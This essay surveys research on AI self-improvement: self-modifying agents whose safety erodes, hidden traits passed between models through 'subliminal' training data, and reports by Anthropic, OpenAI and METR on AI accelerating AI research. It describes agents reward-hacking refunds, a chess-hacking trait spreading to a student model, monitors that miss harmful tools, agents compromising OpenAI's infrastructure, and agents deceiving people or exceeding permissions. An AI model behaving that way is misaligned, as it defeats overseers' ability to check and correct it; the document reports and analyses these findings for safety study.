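| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After adding a warning |
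|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Warning the agent to treat memories as references and not rules, or to consider safety when combining answers, restored only a small part of the lost safety.

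Safety can also fail suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, although an inspection at round 50 would not have revealed the problem.

In the tool experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task that they might build a tool for, then a similar task in which careless use of that tool could do harm. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

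These experiments mostly compared an agent before and after it changed. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that could not modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did ordinary tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools. It then faced new tasks in which those updates might cause harm, for example by leading it to reveal private information to the wrong person.

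The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their copies, but they failed the safety test in 316 of 720 cases, while the copies never failed. The copies' perfect record is misleading because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the copy would pass and the self-modifying agent would fail. In a fairer comparison, which includes every version of the tests tried during the search, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). Even this gap of eight percentage points may overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the search was still looking for tests that the self-modifying agents would fail.

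Tools caused failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

Das and colleagues also tried to catch failures by monitoring the chain of thought of one model, Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool it uses.

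### Why a known failure can persist

A system may keep using a faulty version of itself even after a failure is found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check for permission before they act. The programs were correct at the start, and the models tried to make them cheaper to run.

A typical optimization cached the result of a permission check until the permission's version number changed. The modified program passed every test. The researchers then introduced permissions that depended on another person's approval, which that person could withdraw without changing the version number. The modified program kept acting after approval was withdrawn, while the original, which checked every time, remained correct.

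In 48 of these histories, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. After the rules changed, 22 histories kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old high score, even though each archive contained a correct one. Rescoring the stored programs on the current tests led to a correct choice in all 48. Further tests that combined events in new ways still found unsafe behaviour in six.

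Another cause is the common rule of keeping the current version unless a better one passes the tests. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed repairs failed the tests. In all 14, the rule left the unsafe program running, whereas returning to the original program restored safety. Returning to the original works only if it still passes the current tests. If no stored version passes, the safe choice is to pause.

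The success of repairs also depended on which version of the program the model edited. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when the model edited the failed version, but only one was when it edited the original. The effect was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

With either of two safeguards, fully testing every version or returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests, the final programs were fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run. That saving excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the saving if a program runs only a few times. The results also come from small programs with exact rules about permission, whereas few of the harms in the personal-assistant study can be tested so precisely.

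### Testing for real recursion

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursion by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this definition because each edited agent makes the edits that create its offspring. However, an edited agent isn't necessarily better at making those edits.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself, since editing itself is a coding task. This is open to doubt because, as Liu and colleagues report, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers found that an agent's current score does not always match how productive its descendants are.

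A direct test gives the old and new improvers the same job. Let *Q*(*I*, *s*, *B*) be the average score of the successors that improver *I* produces from a starting system *s* with a budget *B*. The new improver is better, for that system and budget, if

*Q*(*I*_new, *s*, *B*) > *Q*(*I*_old, *s*, *B*).

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean giving the first agent and the best agent the same program to improve, with equal money and time, and scoring the resulting programs on new tasks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that the budget should include the money and time spent finding and checking the new improver, because otherwise a small gain could look worthwhile even if it took an enormous search.

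Comparing the full run with the one in which the starting agent made every edit shows that letting the editor change helped over the whole run, subject to the difference in cost. But the two runs soon had different programs to edit, so the comparison doesn't show that a later editor would beat an earlier one from the same starting point, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) explains. One useful early edit could account for the whole difference, even if no later version edited any better. In the full run, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This difference also has two possible explanations: the later agents may have been better editors, or their code may have been harder to break.

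More direct comparisons have had mixed results. The Self-Taught Optimizer uses a language model to improve other programs and then itself. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, its improved version was a better improver with GPT-4, but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the part that proposes edits, comes with a measure of how much an improver can improve the same starting agent in a fixed number of attempts. Liu and colleagues note that equal numbers of attempts can still use different amounts of resources.

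AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), produced a research agent better than the one people had built. In what they call an "ignition test", its developers then used each of the two agents to improve the same starting agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were about 0.780 and 0.782. The developers called the result inconclusive, though the new agent was at least not obviously worse at improving agents.

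Small experiments like this can miss real differences. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on three Polyglot runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If two improvers varied that much and had three runs each, their averages would have to differ by about five points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Those six runs would cost about $132,000 if each were as expensive as the original SWE-bench run.

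The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI-v1, a system that can revise its own rules for updating its data, scaffold and model. Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting system and with matched budgets, it gained 7.2 points in its second period with revised rules and 4.9 points with the old ones. Over five periods, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points. The matched budgets excluded the resources used to revise the rules, so total resource use was not equal. Gains shrank over time with both sets of rules, so the revised rules raised the total but did not make progress accelerate.

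## What a system can pass to its successor unseen

When one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a suspicious score, people could trace the score to an edit in its code. Such tracing works only if the code fully describes the program. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that the tool that builds a program can add something that the program's source code doesn't contain.

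### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and build each new version by running its source code through the previous version. The new executable therefore depends on the old one as well as the source code.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) first gives a harmless example. In C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To make a compiler translate "\v", a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and builds a new executable. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new executable already translates "\v" to 11. Every later version will translate it correctly too, although the number no longer appears in the source.

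Thompson used the same trick to hide an attack. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password. Whenever it compiled a compiler, it inserted both of these changes into the new executable. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source would still get the attack. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) recounts that Thompson used the attack to gain full control of another group's system. The group didn't notice even when they examined the machine instructions, because the compiler had also altered the tool they used to examine them.

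### Wheeler's reply

For about twenty years, people generally assumed that this attack had no defence. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes one that uses a second, independent compiler. Suppose that executable A supposedly comes from source code S, and that compiling S with A produces A again. The test has three steps:

1. Compile S with the independent compiler. Call the result B.
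2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both are accurate translations of S, so they do the same thing when they run. Given S as input, they must produce the same output, so C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack and the independent compiler doesn't, C will lack the attack and will differ from A.

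The second compiler can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates S correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. The compiler under test must also produce exactly the same output whenever it runs on the same input. Even then, Wheeler makes clear that a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. The source could still be harmful, but people can check that by reading it.

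### Subliminal learning

A language model can also help build its successor by producing text that the successor trains on. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal.

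When Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers and so did its student, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

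### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights, or parameters. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be a table showing how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

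Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the student can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers won't reduce the student's preference for owls, and will usually increase it. When the two models start from different weights, each has its own *J*, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee doesn't hold.

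The theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait will pass on. It also covers only one small training step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the same alignment later in training. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment above, because the teacher got its preference from an instruction, not from a change in its weights. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one particular direction, and that the student learns to make nearly the same shift.

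### Replications and limits

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment on three smaller models. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In one Qwen test, about 78% of the student's answers named Donald Trump as its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% of the control's. But Qwen named some animals, including elephants and dogs, less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

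Inspecting the numbers would have given little warning. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though a stronger classifier might do better.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when every weight was trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that more data brings the effect back. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 distinct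 examples, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Because the same data can be harmless with one training method and not with another, checking the data alone can't settle what a student will learn from it.

Some traits more complicated than a fondness for owls also transfer. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. This resembles Thompson's attack, which also activated only on a particular input. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

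In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which reveal much more than the numbers the teacher chose. The students also fell well short of their teachers.

### Transfer between different models

In the original study, the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo looked for weaker effects in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models whose history they could control. For each pairing, the table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and how much the preference had typically grown in those students.

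| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without them. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using the same model as teacher and student. Those probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

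Ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, trained a Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general questions, after removing the few that touched on sensitive Chinese politics. When asked about such topics, the Llama model denied about 35% of documented facts, compared with about 1% before training. This may not be subliminal learning in the strict sense, because prose can contain faint hints that a filter misses, but a developer who relied on the filter would still have passed on the trait.

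### How far the comparison with compilers holds

In both cases, people can't determine what they have built from what they usually inspect. A model's training data and training code correspond to the source code, and its weights to the executable. But Thompson planted his attack deliberately and it copied itself perfectly, while the owl preference spreads accidentally and imperfectly.

The larger difference is that Wheeler's test needs exact reproducibility, which model training doesn't offer. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained eight teacher models to favour owls, using the same method and changing only the random seed, which also determined each model's training examples. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer. But when asked for numbers, some mostly wrote words instead, and the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5%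 to 96.5%. If a developer built two successors from different ancestors, they would differ in many harmless ways, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. The developer could compare their behaviour on a set of tests, but a match would cover only those tests.

Independent ancestry still helps. A second compiler probably doesn't contain the same attack, and an unrelated model probably doesn't have the same hidden trait or respond to the same hidden signal. A developer could have an unrelated model write some of the training data, or train an unrelated student on the same data and check whether it picks up the same trait. The results for prose and full probabilities show that this protection is partial. It may also weaken as more online text comes from language models, because models that learn from the same text are less independent than they look.

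### How small losses add up

A successor can also lose a property that people want to keep, as when self-modifying agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests. If each handover preserves a property with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* handovers preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the property has about a 61% chance of surviving fifty handovers. For a 95% chance, *p* would have to be about 99.9%.

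In practice, the chance of losing the property at each handover may not be constant or independent of earlier handovers. If it starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth of its value with each generation, because more capable systems are harder to check, the property survives fifty handovers only about 12% of the time.

The loss of a trait can also slow down over generations. Vo and colleagues built three chains of ten generations, training a fresh copy of the same model at each step on numbers from its predecessor. Only the first teacher was given text about owls. It mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation after it in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in only about 0.3% of answers. These figures may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains based on how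 many of their teachers' answers passed the filter.

A trait can even grow stronger. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, which openly expressed traits such as superstitious optimism. When each generation restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. When the researchers instead kept training the same weights to prefer the latest model's answers, some traits grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting limits this growth, but it also discards whatever the earlier rounds had improved, unless the new data can teach it again.

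### Correction between generations

Checking and repairing each generation changes the arithmetic, because a lost property can come back. Suppose that each handover loses the property with probability *q*, and that whenever it is missing, developers notice and restore it in the next generation with probability *r*. Over many generations, the chance that the current system has the property settles at

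*r* / (*q* + *r*).

With *q* = 1% and *r* = 10%, this is about 91%. So even a check that misses nine out of ten losses stops the decline towards zero, as long as it gets a new chance to find each loss in every generation.

If a check can never detect a certain kind of fault, losses from that fault accumulate. If half of all losses are of that kind, the chance of getting through fifty handovers without one is about 78%, however well the check finds the rest. The owl experiment contains a fault of this sort. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. Someone who tested every generation that way would have found nothing. The internal measurements required the original owl-loving teachers, which a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have.

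Developers who find an unwanted trait may not be able to remove it by deleting suspicious data. Conmy trained a Nemotron model on answers from a Gemma model that nearly always chose blackmail in a test scenario, and Nemotron's own blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-playing prompts that seemed responsible left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmailed cut it to 8.7%. Adding 660 honest answers about China from a Gemma model reduced the Llama model's false denials to about 5%. Both repairs used answers from a model of a different family that lacked the unwanted trait, and required knowing which trait to correct.

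## AI doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use their current models for much of the work of building the next ones, so each company is now a self-improvement loop that includes people. Both published measurements of that loop in 2026. Their models are very good at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified, but much less good at deciding which experiments are worth running. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of the evidence for that estimate is confidential.

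### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea. Changes in engineering are the easiest to count. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was a few percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude.

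In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity, not quality. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same job. People also ask a model for things they would have done without if a person had to write the code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

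Staff estimates are lower than the code count but also have problems. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. The group also suggests that Anthropic publish its senior researchers' views, with a precise definition of what they are estimating.

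More code also needs more checking, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. All of those bugs had reached production despite the checks in place at the time, so catching a third is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

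Some of Anthropic's other figures also rely on Claude's judgment. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. A model used as a judge can miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

### A fixed experiment

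The clearest result comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI model, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

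Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup for real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The human figure is also for reaching a particular speed, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get in several weeks. The comparison between models is more informative because the models all had the same goal and checks.

This test resembles the one proposed for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an old and a new improver start from the same program. On this small part of AI development, the later Claude was a far better improver than the earlier one. The result doesn't show how much of that difference came from the earlier Claude, since Anthropic's researchers and computing power also contributed to Mythos Preview.

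### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

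| Moments | Model | How often the model's step was better |
|---|---|---|
| 129 at which the researcher went astray | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| The same 129 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 at which the researcher chose well | Various Claude models | About 20% |

The first set favours the model, because almost any alternative may beat a choice that turned out badly. The second favours the researcher, because a choice that turned out well may be hard to beat. Suppose researchers' decisions were all of these two kinds, and Mythos Preview's rate on the second kind was also 20%. Its suggestions would win more than half the time overall only if over two thirds of the decisions were detours.

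The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, because both models were tested on the same moments. But researchers would find it hard to use the model's advice to do better research. They don't know when they are about to take a detour, and if they took the advice every time, they would give up many good choices to avoid the bad ones.

People also set the direction in Anthropic's more ambitious trials. In one, Claude agents designed every experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but humans chose the problem and the scoring rules.

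Anthropic argues that Claude's weakness in choosing problems matters less than it seems, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. Whether this argument holds depends mainly on whether good choices are already the scarce input. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and experiments still use computing power even when they take almost no human time. Both facts make it more valuable to choose experiments well, so a weakness in choosing could slow the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes.

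### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the problems. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to decide that it had reached the goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

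By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as three days of "research output", but it measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds a full workday. The 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, which is only roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

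The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the computing available to researchers had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

Agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, so those successes depended partly on a person noticing that the agent needed help. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its automatic classifier couldn't determine, so the figures are probably more representative of tasks with clear results.

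OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the project's code can take thousands of lines. But the company also says that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system.

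OpenAI has tried to slow this work down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on work with its model Astra. In the following week, the share of its graphics processors working on Astra fell by 59.2%, but work on other models grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total use in these workloads therefore fell by only about 2%. Checking that a laboratory has slowed down would require looking at all of its computing, not just the computing for one model.

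### The same pattern in outside tests

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside investigation, found a similar divide earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used these models. METR combined this information with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges of its own.

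According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. These projects included finding security flaws, making programs faster and recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

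This evidence makes it less likely that the pattern results only from how Anthropic and OpenAI measured their own models. It doesn't directly confirm the companies' figures, because strategic judgment in a hacking challenge is a different skill from choosing a research problem.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to have finished. Some apparently successful runs on its longer tasks turned out to be cheating. An automatic judge could count such runs as successes, which is a reason for caution about the success rates both companies report.

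### METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in one of its regular risk reports that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

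METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, which gave readers no good way to tell that the conclusion was right.

Another objection, which became more important later in the year, was that the report focused mostly on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before that.

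### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated that possibility. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

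The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
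| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including confidential evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Combining benchmarks also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and varying that assumption gives a much wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and that the METR team was not unanimous in its overall judgment.

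The estimate of 1.4 has several possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case comparing them would understate Anthropic's progress. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its later pace look more impressive.

The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in progress more plausible. With only the released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR dated each model from the day when most employees could use it, which outsiders cannot know.

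All of these scores come from well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader real-world abilities. So even if the pace on this index has doubled, progress may be slower in the part of research where the models are weakest.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory can speed up because it has more computing power, more staff or a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% figure means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI.

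Anthropic staff disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Progress has sped up before for a different reason. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appeared in 2024, during METR's earlier comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a further doubling after October 2025. But the earlier acceleration shows that faster progress is weak evidence of AI automating research, so the case for AI as the cause depends heavily on what METR learned inside the company.

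In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though they don't contradict a doubling of overall progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not expand at the same rate, so researchers must become much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) very roughly estimates that they must become ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

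According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR therefore mostly measured people doing research faster with AI.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since any competitor would value a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But the removal leaves the public with a headline estimate and a table of what METR had and hadn't been able to discuss.

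METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. A check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague who had no such conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

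In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version of the report added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

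The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Cotra describes two conditions in the version from July 2026:

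1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

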